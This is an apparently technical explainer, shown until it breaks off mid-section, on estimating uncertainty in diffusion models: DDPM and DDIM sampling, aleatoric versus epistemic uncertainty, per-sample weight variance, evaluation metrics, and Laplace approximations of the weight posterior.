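# Uncertainty in diffusion models: what the weights leave unknown and how much the samples vary

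## How does a diffusion model make a sample, and what can be uncertain about it?

A diffusion model is a generative model, which means it learns from a collection of examples, such as photographs, and produces new examples that resemble them. It starts from random noise and removes the noise over many steps. At each step, a neural network predicts the noise still in the sample. Image generators such as Stable Diffusion work this way, and researchers have applied the same method to time series, molecules and text. Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, trace the idea through three lines of research that had different starting points. All three combine a fixed process that turns data into noise with a learned process that runs in the opposite direction.

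A diffusion model's samples are very good on average, but individual samples may not be. Jazbec, Wong-Toi and colleagues (2025) note in *Generative Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* that even the best models produce some images that have artefacts or do not match the request, so a user may have to generate several and pick one by eye. Kou, Gan and colleagues (2023) described the same problem in *BayesDiff* and explained that the usual quality measures do not help because they score a large set of images rather than each image. Inspection by eye is much less informative for a synthetic time series or a molecule than for an image.

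A user would like each sample to come with a number that is high when the sample is likely to be faulty. One candidate is a measure of how firmly the training data determined the network's behaviour on that sample. To judge this measure, we need to know where chance and error enter the process.

### From data to noise and back

Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (DDPM for short), gave the method the form that most later work starts from. Write a clean data point as $x_0$. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels this is a list of 3,072 numbers, scaled to lie between −1 and 1. The forward process corrupts it in $T$ steps, and Ho and colleagues used $T = 1000$. Each step shrinks the image slightly and adds a little Gaussian noise, meaning random numbers from the bell-shaped normal distribution:

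$$x_t = \sqrt{1-\beta_t}\,x_{t-1} + \sqrt{\beta_t}\,\times \text{fresh standard normal noise}$$

The $\beta_t$ are small constants that rise evenly from 0.0001 at the first step to 0.02 at the last. Now let $\alpha_t = 1-\beta_t$, and let $\bar\alpha_t$ be the product $\alpha_1\alpha_2\cdots\alpha_t$. The first $t$ steps then collapse into one:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon$$

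where $\varepsilon$ is standard normal noise of the same size as the image. At step 1000 the factor $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}$ is about 0.006, so almost nothing of the picture survives.

The forward process involves no learning. The learning happens in the denoiser, $\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t)$, a neural network that takes a noisy sample and its step number and outputs a prediction of $\varepsilon$. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine what it computes. Training repeats one exercise a great many times: pick a training image, pick a step, draw some noise, mix the two by the formula above, and compare the network's prediction with the noise that actually went in. The quantity to minimise is the average squared error,

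$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \varepsilon - \varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t)\rVert^2$$

with $\mathbb{E}$ denoting the average over images, steps and noise.

Even a perfect network cannot reduce this loss to zero. Many different clean images could have led to the same noisy one, and the output that minimizes squared error is the average of those clean images. Ranganath and Singhal (2026) explain the same principle for flow matching, a close relative of diffusion, in *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models*. The raw training error is therefore a poor guide to what a network has failed to learn, because part of that error would remain with any weights.

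To make a new sample, the reverse chain starts with pure noise $x_T$ and applies the following update for $t = T, T-1, \ldots, 1$:

$$x_{t-1} = a_t x_t - b_t\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t, t) + \sigma_t z, \qquad a_t = \frac{1}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}, \qquad b_t = \frac{\beta_t}{\sqrt{\alpha_t}\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}}$$

The notation $a_t$ and $b_t$ comes from *Quantifying Epistemic Uncertainty in Diffusion Models* (Gupta, Meyer and colleagues, 2026). The coefficient $a_t$ undoes the shrinking of the forward step, and $b_t$ sets how much of the predicted noise to subtract. The last term adds fresh standard normal noise $z$, scaled by $\sigma_t$, to pick at random among the many slightly cleaner images compatible with the current noisy one. Ho and colleagues tried setting the variance $\sigma_t^2$ to $\beta_t$ and to $\beta_t(1-\bar\alpha_{t-1})/(1-\bar\alpha_t)$, and found similar results. The final step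 adds no noise.

Each update is small. At $t = 1000$ the coefficients are $a_t \approx 1.010$ and $b_t \approx 0.020$, so the sampler removes about two per cent of the predicted noise. But each step's output is the next step's input, so an early error changes what the denoiser receives at every later step.

### Two ways to run the chain

DDPM is a stochastic sampler: it draws new random numbers as it goes. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (DDIM), noticed that the training loss depends only on how noisy an image is at each level and is indifferent to the path between levels. One trained network therefore fits a whole family of reverse rules. In their version the sampler first estimates the clean image,

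$$\hat{x}_0 = \frac{x_t - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}}$$

and then moves back up to the noise level of step $t-1$:

$$x_{t-1} = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_{t-1}}\,\hat{x}_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}-\sigma_t^2}\;\varepsilon_\theta(x_t,t) + \sigma_t z$$

One choice of $\sigma_t$ recovers DDPM, and setting $\sigma_t = 0$ gives DDIM, a deterministic sampler. The DDIM update has the same form and the same $a_t$ as before, but no random term, and $b_t = \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}/\sqrt{\alpha_t} - \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_{t-1}}$. (The DDIM paper uses $\alpha_t$ for what DDPM calls $\bar\alpha_t$.)

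A sample's noise draw is the set of all the random numbers used to make it. For a 32-by-32 color image and 1,000 steps, the DDPM noise draw contains about three million numbers, while the DDIM noise draw contains only the 3,072 in the starting noise. Under DDIM, the starting noise and the weights together determine the image. When Song and colleagues ran the same starting noise through 20 steps and through 1,000, the two images often had very similar main features. Under DDPM, the same starting noise leads to widely different images. Testing how a given sample would have changed under other weights requires keeping the noise draw fixed, which is trivial with DDIM but requires storing or regenerating every injected noise term with DDPM.

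DDIM also works with far fewer steps. Song and colleagues used a single trained network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, and measured the results by FID, a distance between generated and real images for which lower is better:

| Sampler | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDIM | 13.36 | 6.84 | 4.67 | 4.16 | 4.04 |
| DDPM | 41.07 | 18.36 | 8.01 | 5.78 | 4.73 |

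These DDPM figures use the smaller of the two noise variances. With the larger variance, DDPM scored 3.17 at 1,000 steps, better than DDIM, but its score worsened drastically to 367.43 at ten steps.

### Weights that the data leave open

Training ends with one set of weights, but other sets would have fitted the data almost as well. A weight posterior, written $p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D})$ with $\mathcal{D}$ for the training data, is a probability distribution over all of them. Bayes' rule gives it as

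$$p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \propto p(\theta)\,p(\mathcal{D} \mid \theta)$$

that is, how plausible the weights were beforehand, times how well they account for the data. Nobody can compute this exactly for a modern diffusion model, which according to Jazbec and colleagues has from 100 million to more than a billion weights, so researchers work with approximations, such as a normal distribution centred on the trained weights.

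Given a posterior, one can feed the same input to several plausible networks and see whether they agree. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), a general introduction to the subject, describes how the networks are expected to disagree little where training points are dense and more where they are sparse. Kou and colleagues build on this idea by using disagreement to find bad images, reasoning that a realistic image should lie close to the training data. That assumption is reasonable, but it can fail because an unusual but flawless image also lies where the data are sparse.

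To separate disagreement among networks from ordinary variety among samples, one needs a little probability theory. The variance of a quantity is its average squared distance from its mean. The covariance of two quantities measures how far they rise and fall together. For a whole image the covariances form a matrix, with each pixel value's variance on the diagonal and one entry for every pair elsewhere, which for 3,072 values already means more than nine million entries. The law of total variance splits the variance of any output $X$, say the brightness of one pixel, in two:

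$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}(X \mid \theta)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_\theta\big(\mathbb{E}[X \mid \theta]\big)$$

Suppose only two sets of weights, A and B, are plausible, and equally so. Across many noise draws, the pixel averages 0.4 under A with a variance of 0.01, and 0.6 under B with a variance of 0.03. The first term is the average of the two variances, 0.02. The second is the variance of the two means, which is 0.01 because each mean is 0.1 from their midpoint. The total is 0.03. If more training data pulls the means together, to 0.49 and 0.51, the second term drops to 0.0001. The first can stay at 0.02 because it reflects the variety that the model is supposed to produce. Researchers call the first term aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty.

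Gupta and colleagues apply the matrix version of this law to a single DDPM step. Given $x_t$, the weights affect the update only through the denoiser, so for each pixel the first term is the injected noise variance $\sigma_t^2$ and the second is $b_t^2$ times the variance of the predicted noise across plausible weights. The first term is much larger. At $t = 1000$, $\sigma_t^2$ is about 0.02 and $b_t^2$ is about 0.0004. If the predicted noise for some pixel had a variance of 0.01 across plausible weights, the second term would be 0.000004, about five thousand times smaller than the first and too small to notice in the total variance.

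### Where a bad sample comes from

Ranganath and Singhal divide the errors of diffusion models into four kinds: those from a network that cannot represent the truth, from finite data and imperfect optimisation, from taking finite steps, and from inconsistent assumptions in training and sampling, such as different noise schedules. They warn that these errors interact and do not simply add up. An unlucky noise draw is another source of error. Of all these, a weight posterior directly represents only the error from limited data.

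A network is misspecified if none of its possible weights gives the right denoiser. The posterior covers only the weights of this one network, so the plausible weights may all give similar wrong denoisers, and more data will only make those denoisers more similar. *Position* (2025), a critique of current methods for estimating epistemic uncertainty, counts this error as a component of epistemic uncertainty, separate from the variation that comes from the data sample and the training procedure. In the law above, the term covers only variation across plausible weights, so epistemic uncertainty can be low even when the error is large.

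An exact posterior over the weights depends on the data, the prior and the network, so imperfect training does not affect it. But if training stops at poor weights, an approximation centred on the trained weights will be centred on those poor weights. Training several networks from different random starts would show some of this variation, but each network needs its own training run.

Using too few steps causes sampler error. In the DDIM results above, FID fell from 13.36 to 4.04 as the number of steps increased, with the same weights throughout, so a distribution over weights cannot capture that difference. Theoretical work also separates sampler error from network error. Lu (2026), in *A Mathematical Introduction to Diffusion Models*, takes the network's error as given and bounds its effect alongside that of the step size. *From Score Learning to Discretized Sampling* (2026) derives a single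 bound with separate terms for generalisation from finite data, optimisation and discretisation. The forward process also ends very near pure noise without quite reaching it, but this mismatch is negligible in practice, and Ho and colleagues put it at about 0.00001 bits per dimension.

The noise draw also makes samples vary. Most of this variation is wanted, since two different pictures of a dog can both be good samples. But some draws lead the chain into regions where the training data were sparse, and there the networks that are plausible given the data may well disagree. A weight posterior does not represent the randomness of the draw, but it can capture how uncertain the network's output is in the region the draw leads to. For this reason Jazbec and colleagues compute their uncertainty separately for every noise draw.

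### How researchers score the results

The Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, comes from *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (2017). It passes real and generated images through Inception, an image-classification network, and compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the resulting features, with $r$ for real and $g$ for generated:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2\big(\Sigma_r^{1/2}\Sigma_g\Sigma_r^{1/2}\big)^{1/2}\Big)$$

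A lower FID does not always mean better individual images. Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, describe a case in which giving Stable Diffusion 1.5 more denoising steps improved ImageReward, which scores each image separately, but worsened FID. Two thirds of the increase in FID came from one shift in the features, towards simpler pictures with a single subject.

FID combines image quality and variety in one score, while precision roughly measures quality and recall roughly measures variety. *Improved Precision and Recall Metric for Assessing Generative Models* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2019) defines precision as the share of generated images that fall within the region of feature space occupied by real images, and recall as the share of real images that fall within the region occupied by generated ones. The paper also compares two versions of a face generator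 that had almost equal FID, although nearly all the images from one were of low quality.

FID, precision and recall describe sets of images, so researchers test an uncertainty score for single images indirectly, by filtering. Jazbec and colleagues, following earlier work, generate 12,000 images, keep the 10,000 with the lowest uncertainty, and compare them on all three measures with 10,000 images chosen at random. Recall is especially important here because removing images that are merely unusual can raise precision while reducing variety.

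When individual cases have been labelled as faulty or sound, AUROC is a more direct measure. It is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty case has a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen sound one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every uncertainty estimate by a hundred would not change it.

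## How does uncertainty about the weights differ from variation among samples?

The weights and the noise draw together determine a finished sample. Let $z$ now stand for the whole noise draw (in the update rule above it was one step's share), and let $g_\theta(z)$ be the value of one pixel in the sample that weights $\theta$ make from it. Imagine a large table with a row for every plausible set of weights, a column for every noise draw, and the resulting pixel value in each cell. Three variances come out of this table:

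- **Noise variance**, $\mathrm{Var}_z(g_\theta(z))$, is the variance along one row. The weights stay the same while the noise draw changes. This is aleatoric uncertainty.
- **Weight variance**, $\mathrm{Var}_\theta(g_\theta(z))$, is the variance down one column. The noise draw stays the same while the weights change. For a single sample, this is epistemic uncertainty.
- **Predictive variance**, $\mathrm{Var}_{\theta,z}(g_\theta(z))$, is the variance over all the cells at once.

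Each row has only one noise variance, which describes a model and can't be used to distinguish good samples from bad ones. Each column has its own weight variance. Gupta and colleagues and Jazbec and colleagues both define their scores for single samples down the columns, but Gupta and colleagues measure the spread of the raw values, while Jazbec and colleagues measure that of image features.

### An example with an exact answer

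Suppose the data are single numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A model has to learn the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $s$ from $n = 100$ of them. For data like these, a deterministic sampler that takes many small steps turns the starting noise $z$ into

$$x_0 = \mu + s z$$

so $\mu$ and $s$ play the part of the weights. After 100 data points, the plausible values of $\mu$ have a variance of about $1/n$, those of $s$ have a variance of about $1/(2n)$, and the two are independent. Holding $z$ fixed therefore gives

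$$\mathrm{Var}_\theta(x_0) \approx \frac{1}{n} + \frac{z^2}{2n}$$

| Starting noise $z$ | Sample | Weight variance, $n = 100$ | Weight variance, $n = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 0 | 0.010 | 0.00010 |
| 1 | about 1 | 0.015 | 0.00015 |
| 3 | about 3 | 0.055 | 0.00055 |

The noise variance is $s^2$, which is about 1 for any $n$. More data make it a more accurate estimate of the true variance but do not shrink it. The weight variance falls in proportion to $1/n$. It also differs between samples, and for any $n$ it is 5.5 times as large at $z = 3$ as at $z = 0$. This is because an error in $s$ is multiplied by $z$, so it hardly matters near the mean but is tripled at $z = 3$, where the training data are sparse. The sample at $z = 3$ is still valid, since a normal distribution should occasionally produce such values.

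The weight variance of a sample also differs from the epistemic term in the law of total variance, which is the variance of the row means. Here that term is the variance of $\mu$ alone, 0.010, while the weight variance averaged over all noise draws is 0.015. The average weight variance is larger because it includes the effect of $s$. Increasing $s$ moves high samples up and low samples down but leaves the row mean unchanged. The predictive variance is 1.015, the sum of 0.010 for the row means and 1.005 for the average noise variance. Adding the average weight variance to the average noise variance gives 1.020 because it counts the effect of $s$ twice.

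Suppose instead that the data are −1 and +1 in equal numbers, and that the model learns only the proportion of each. A deterministic sampler turns low starting noise $z$ into −1 and high starting noise into +1, and the learned proportion sets the cut-off between them. With 100 data points, the proportion is uncertain by about 0.05, which moves the cut-off by about 0.125 either way. At $z = 1$, nearly all plausible weights give +1, so the weight variance is close to zero. At $z = 0$, half give −1 and half give +1, so the weight variance is 1, the largest possible, even though either value would be a perfect sample. Similarly, the same noise draw in an image model could produce a good picture of a cat under some weights and a good picture of a dog under others.

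### One step and the finished sample

The previous section described the one-step split of Gupta and colleagues pixel by pixel. For the whole image at once, it reads

$$\mathrm{Cov}(x_{t-1} \mid x_t) \approx \sigma_t^2 I + b_t^2\, J_t \Sigma_\theta J_t^\top$$

$I$ is the identity matrix, so the injected noise has the same variance in every pixel and no covariance between pixels. In the second term, $\Sigma_\theta$ is the covariance matrix of the weights. The parameter Jacobian $J_t$ has a row for every pixel value and a column for every weight, and each entry is the rate at which that pixel's predicted noise changes with that weight. A small change $\delta$ in the weights changes the predicted noise by about $J_t\delta$, which has covariance $J_t\Sigma_\theta J_t^\top$. The split into two terms is exact, and only the linear form of the second term is an approximation.

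Suppose one weight is uncertain, with variance 0.04, and the predicted noise of two pixels rises by 0.5 for each unit of that weight. Each prediction has a variance of $0.5^2 \times 0.04 = 0.01$, and their covariance is also 0.01, so the two predictions are perfectly correlated. An error in one weight can therefore shift a whole region of an image, whereas the noise injected at a single step disturbs each pixel independently.

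Summing these terms over all steps does not give the corresponding terms for the finished sample. In the DDPM noise schedule, the $\beta_t$ add up to about 10 over 1,000 steps, but a pixel value between −1 and 1 cannot have a variance above 1. The sum is far too large because later steps remove most of the noise that earlier steps inject.

The one-step formula takes $x_t$ as given. In a real chain, $x_t$ already depends on the weights and on all the earlier noise, and the denoiser responds to both. Noise that the sampler adds at step 500 passes through 499 more applications of the denoiser, so its effect on the final image depends on the weights. Because every step uses the same weights, the errors they cause at different steps are correlated, and the variances of those errors do not simply add. Gupta and colleagues accept that calculating the uncertainty of the final sample requires carrying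 the one-step terms along the chain.

At any one step, the variance of the injected noise, $\sigma_t^2$, is the same for every sample, so including it cannot change how the samples rank by uncertainty. By the end of the chain, the noise may have affected each sample differently, so including it can change the ranking.

### A prompt, a sample or a pixel

All three variances depend on what is being scored. If it is a text prompt or an input image, the noise draw is not part of it and should vary. Weight uncertainty about a prompt is then how much the distribution of possible outputs would change under other weights. In the normal example, the mean or the spread would change. A prompt with low weight uncertainty can still occasionally produce a sample with high weight variance.

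A score for one sample holds the noise draw fixed, but it still has to combine the uncertainty in thousands of image values. Kou and colleagues add up the variances of all the pixels. Gupta and colleagues use the trace of the covariance matrix, which is the same sum and ignores covariances between pixels. Very different images can have the same sum. If all 3,072 values of a small colour image have a variance of 0.001, the total is about 3, which could reflect a slight uncertainty about overall brightness that nobody would notice. If 30 values have a variance of 0.1 and the rest have none, the total is also 3, but the image may have a garbled patch. Jazbec and colleagues object to pixel sums because two images can look almost identical and still have very different pixel values. They instead compare features from CLIP, a network trained on images and captions, but this comparison doesn't show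 where in the image the problem lies.

A map of pixel variances shows where in the image the uncertainty is. But it measures how much each pixel would change under other weights, and a pixel can change because an object has moved slightly, even if neither version of the image contains an error.

### Asking for variety and asking for the truth

Someone who asks an image generator for a picture of a dog has no particular dog in mind. The noise variance measures the variety among the pictures the generator could produce, and a very low value would be a defect because the pictures would all look much alike. Calling this variance uncertainty is a little misleading because there is no fact to be uncertain about.

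The same number means something else when the model has to reconstruct one true image, for instance from a blurred photograph. A perfect model would still give different answers for different noise draws, because many sharp images could have produced the same blur. The spread of those answers would measure how uncertain the true image remains given the photograph. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty with Random Forests* (2020) makes the more general point that even someone who knows the true probabilities exactly does not know the outcome, and that this remaining uncertainty is aleatoric.

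In reconstruction, noise variance also predicts error. If the model's probabilities are right, the true and sampled pixel values are independent draws from the same distribution, so the expected squared difference between them is twice the noise variance. For a noise variance of 0.01, the expected squared error of one sample is 0.02, and averaging many samples reduces it to about 0.01. This relation doesn't apply to the picture of a dog, because there is no true value to compare with.

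*JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classifiers, notes that measuring additional features can reduce aleatoric uncertainty, which is usually described as irreducible. Doing so amounts to changing the problem. For example, more training data would not sharpen a blurred photograph, but a second photograph from closer up would help.

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019), a standard introduction, illustrates the two kinds of uncertainty with a weather forecaster. She may be very certain that the chance of rain is 50 per cent, or she may estimate it at 20 per cent but be very unsure of that estimate because she lacks data. The paper adds that the source of the uncertainty may not matter to someone who must decide now. That seems right for reconstruction, where a doctor who wants to know how far a reconstructed scan might be from the truth needs the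 predictive variance, whether it comes from the blur or from the weights. For a generated picture of a dog, the predictive variance would mostly reflect the variety of possible pictures, so the weight variance is the better candidate for a warning.

### One method, two labels

BayesDiff, Kou and colleagues' method, updates the variance of every pixel at each denoising step. Gupta and colleagues describe the result as total predictive uncertainty and object that it combines uncertainty about the weights with variation from the sampling noise. Jazbec and colleagues write that BayesDiff "estimates epistemic uncertainty". Both descriptions can be correct because they apply to different samplers.

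Kou and colleagues fix the starting noise and assign it zero variance. Their update for DDPM adds $\beta_t$, the variance of the injected noise, at every step, while their update for DDIM has no such term. The final variance therefore includes both uncertainty about the weights and all the noise injected after the start when they use DDPM, but only uncertainty about the weights when they use DDIM. They ran their main experiments with DDIM and DPM-Solver, another deterministic sampler, so the description by Jazbec and colleagues fits those experiments.

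In the normal example, the starting noise has almost no influence on the finished sample under DDPM with 1,000 steps; the correlation between them is about 0.006. The exact variance from the weights and the later noise together is therefore about 1.015 for practically every starting noise, so it could not be used to rank samples. Under DDIM, the exact variance ranges from 0.010 at $z = 0$ to 0.055 at $z = 3$. BayesDiff only approximates these quantities, and Jazbec and colleagues point out that it draws new weights at every step, so even its DDIM estimate need not equal the weight variance as defined above.

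Gupta and colleagues argue that existing methods are often unreliable because they mix the two kinds of uncertainty. One of their own results suggests that this is at most part of the explanation. They trained a small model on points in nine clusters on a square grid and looked at generated points between the clusters, where there are hardly any training data. BayesDiff did not give these points high uncertainty scores under DDPM or under DDIM, which injects no noise. Mixing therefore can't explain the DDIM result. The cause may be the restriction to last-layer weights or the way BayesDiff carries the variance from one sampling step to the next.

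The word "aleatoric" has at least three meanings in this small literature, and none of the three described here is the variance across complete noise draws. For Gupta and colleagues it is the noise that the sampler injects, and *Uncertainty-Calibrated Diffusion for Reliable 3D Molecular Graph Generation* (2026) uses it in the same way. Under that definition, switching from DDPM to DDIM can eliminate aleatoric uncertainty, although the samples remain about as varied as before. The injected noise is therefore a property of the sampler and doesn't measure variety in the data. For Jazbec and colleagues, aleatoric uncertainty corresponds to a noise term in their statistical model of the image features, and they set this term to a small constant. De Vita and Belagiannis use the word for how strongly the denoiser's output reacts to random disturbances of its input.

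### Is the two-way division sound?

Confusion over these labels extends beyond diffusion models. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024) argue that machine-learning researchers use the words "aleatoric" and "epistemic" for many more than two quantities. "Aleatoric" has meant the randomness in the training data, the randomness in the data used for evaluation, the uncertainty a model would have left after unlimited data, and the average uncertainty of the models that are currently plausible. These quantities may coincide in special cases but generally differ. In the normal-distribution example, the true variance is 1, but a model with 100 data points could easily learn a variance of 0.86 or 1.14. The learned variance is therefore an uncertain estimate of the variation in the data.

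"Epistemic" has a similar problem. Researchers have used it for uncertainty about the weights, for the resulting disagreement among outputs, and for the amount by which more data would reduce uncertainty. Uncertainty about the weights need not make the outputs uncertain. If a network uses two weights only through their sum, the data may determine the sum exactly but leave each weight undetermined. Bickford Smith and colleagues also show that the usual measure of disagreement can be a poor estimate of the long-run reduction in uncertainty, even in very simple models that are guaranteed to converge to the truth.

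One proposal is to choose a measure of uncertainty by starting from the decision a person has to make and the loss that follows from a mistake. If the loss is squared error, the measure is variance. If the task is to state probabilities and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual outcome, the measure is entropy. One can then ask how much a particular way of collecting data is expected to reduce that uncertainty. The proposal gives some reason to doubt pixel variance as a measure, since a person deciding whether to keep a generated picture hardly cares about squared pixel error.

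Another objection is that disagreement between models may not be the right measure of epistemic uncertainty. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) considers a case where only two models remain plausible, which give opposite answers with complete certainty. Epistemic uncertainty is then at its maximum if it is defined as disagreement, but close to zero if it depends on how many models are still plausible. The noise draw $z = 0$ in the example with −1 and +1 produces this situation, and its weight variance of 1 depends on the first definition.

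*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that two common definitions of epistemic uncertainty cannot both hold in general. One defines it as disagreement among plausible models, and the other as whatever disappears as training data accumulate. The proof uses an unknown yes-or-no fact that fully determines the answer but leaves no trace in the data one normally collects. The plausible models disagree, so the uncertainty is epistemic by the first definition, but no amount of the usual data reduces it. A single observation of a different kind would remove it. Similarly, if an image model has seen houses only from the front, a million more front views may not help it draw the back of one, but a few photographs from behind would.

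The labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" also don't reliably indicate what a measure is useful for. *Position: Predictive Uncertainty Is Not Enough* (2026) cites an experiment by Mucsányi and colleagues in which measures labelled aleatoric were better than epistemic ones at detecting inputs unlike the training data, a task at which epistemic uncertainty is supposed to excel.

Defenders of the division reply that it makes sense once one states the setting. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026), a theoretical paper on measures of uncertainty, recounts the defence by Sale and colleagues. They argue that what counts as reducible depends on what may change, such as the amount of data, the measured features or the type of model, and that the critics have refuted particular formulas and hidden assumptions but not the distinction itself. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist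 in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) had made much the same point with a coin toss, which most models treat as chance but which someone who knew the coin's exact physical state could predict. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) likewise says that, for many practical sources of uncertainty, the split depends on the chosen class of models.

This reply seems to me too quick if it suggests that stating the setting is a formality.

 

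The weight variance of a sample can depend strongly on the model class. When the normal model is fitted to the data that are always −1 or +1, it learns a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. At $z = 0$ it produces the value 0, which never occurs in the data, with a weight variance of 0.010, the lowest of any of its samples. The correct model has a weight variance of 1 at the same noise draw. Gupta and colleagues write that epistemic uncertainty decreases with more data or as the model class comes closer to the true process. More data does lower the weight variance of both models at any fixed noise draw other than $z = 0$, but moving from the normal model to the correct one raises the weight variance at $z = 0$ a hundredfold.

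*Subjective Risk Decomposition* goes further than the defenders and examines which resource would reduce any given uncertainty. Its experiments use a classification task with known true probabilities. Even with 20,000 training examples, very small neural networks remained more uncertain than the true probabilities warranted, and an observer could easily have mistaken the excess for noise in the data. Wider networks removed it. A large enough network trained on few examples was overconfident, and more data made it more uncertain and brought its predictions closer to the true probabilities. A corresponding statement about uncertainty in a diffusion model would specify the network, the source of any further training data, and whether the noise draw stays fixed.

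## How can one obtain a distribution over the weights of a trained model?

Training produces one set of weights, but calculating the weight variance of a sample requires many. Most work on diffusion models draws the others from the Laplace approximation, a normal distribution centred on the trained weights. The distribution is wider for weights that can change without raising the training loss much, because the data leave many values of those weights plausible. *Active Learning for Channel Knowledge Map Construction via Bayesian Inference Diffusion Models* (2026), on mapping radio channels, uses this method instead of several alternatives, including ensembles and dropout, because it needs no retraining.

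### A normal distribution around the trained weights

Suppose there are $n$ training pairs, each consisting of a noisy sample $x_i$ at step $t_i$ and the noise $\varepsilon_i$ that went into it. Treat the denoiser's errors as normal with variance 1, and suppose that before training every weight had a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $1/\lambda$. Bayes' rule then gives

$$-\log p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \lVert \varepsilon_i - \varepsilon_\theta(x_i,t_i)\rVert^2 + \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\lVert\theta\rVert^2 + \text{constant}$$

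The term with $\lambda$ is the same as weight decay, a penalty on large weights that is common in training. Kou and colleagues use this correspondence to treat the trained weights $\hat\theta$ as the most probable ones. At the most probable weights the slope is zero, so close to them

$$-\log p(\theta \mid \mathcal{D}) \approx \text{constant} + \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta-\hat\theta)^\top A\,(\theta-\hat\theta)$$

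where $A$ is the matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian. A normal distribution with covariance $A^{-1}$ has exactly this form. Differentiating twice gives

$$A = \sum_i J_i^\top J_i \;-\; \sum_i\sum_k r_{ik}\,\nabla^2_\theta\,\varepsilon_{\theta,k}(x_i,t_i) \;+\; \lambda I$$

Here $J_i$ is the parameter Jacobian at training pair $i$, and $r_{ik}$ is the error in the $k$-th value of the predicted noise. The middle sum is expensive and can make $A$ imply negative variances. Dropping it leaves

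$$\Sigma_\theta \approx (H + \lambda I)^{-1}, \qquad H = \sum_i J_i^\top J_i$$

$H$ is the generalized Gauss-Newton matrix. *FSP-Laplace* (2024) explains that it is the exact Hessian when the network is replaced by its linear approximation around $\hat\theta$, and that it never implies a negative variance. *Influence Functions for Scalable Data Attribution in Diffusion Models* (Mlodozeniec et al., 2024) derives the matrix for the denoising loss and notes that it is also exact when the training errors are zero. A denoiser's errors are never all zero, but a perfect denoiser's errors average to zero for any given noisy input, so the terms in the middle sum mostly cancel over a large training set.

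When the model is a mean estimated from $n$ observations of variance 1, every $J_i$ equals 1 and $H = n$. The variance is then $1/(n+\lambda)$, which for small $\lambda$ is close to the $1/n$ in the earlier example.

The Laplace approximation describes the posterior only near one solution. Raha, Khare and Patra (2026) point out in *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* that no general theory guarantees its accuracy for the whole posterior of a deep network, which may have many separate peaks.

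### Damping and the directions that data leave open

Suppose a prediction depends on two weights, and in all 100 training pairs it depends only on their sum. Then

$$H = 100\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix has no inverse because the training data do not constrain the difference between the weights. Adding $\lambda I$ makes it invertible and leaves the difference with its prior variance. With $\lambda = 1$, the variance of the prediction is 0.010 for a familiar input, which uses the sum of the weights, and 0.50 for an unusual input that uses the first weight alone. The Laplace approximation therefore gives a high variance to predictions that depend on combinations of the weights that the training data do not constrain.

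Almost all of the 0.50 comes from $\lambda$, which researchers call damping when they add it mainly to make the matrix invertible. With $\lambda = 10^{-6}$, the variance of the unusual prediction would be about 500,000, while the variance of the familiar one would hardly change. Gupta and colleagues report using $10^{-6}$ in their experiments, but their implementation notes describe tuning the damping on a small validation set.

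The number of observations is also partly a matter of convention. A training image can be noised again and again, and every noisy copy adds a term to $H$. If 100 images yield 100,000 pairs and each pair counts as an independent observation, the variance shrinks a thousandfold without a single new image. Gupta and colleagues define $H$ as an average over training pairs, which avoids this. But the average version equals

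$$\Big(\tfrac{1}{n}H + \lambda I\Big)^{-1} = n\,(H + n\lambda I)^{-1}$$

so it is $n$ times the covariance that one would get from the sum with damping $n\lambda$. In the model of a mean, it gives a variance close to 1 whether there are 100 observations or 10,000. The factor $n$ does not affect how samples rank, but an uncertainty that stays at 1 does not have the property that Gupta and colleagues attribute to epistemic uncertainty, of decreasing with more data. Their theoretical analysis switches to the sum. *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces* (2026) uses the average deliberately, calls the result a generalized posterior and calibrates the prior variance separately.

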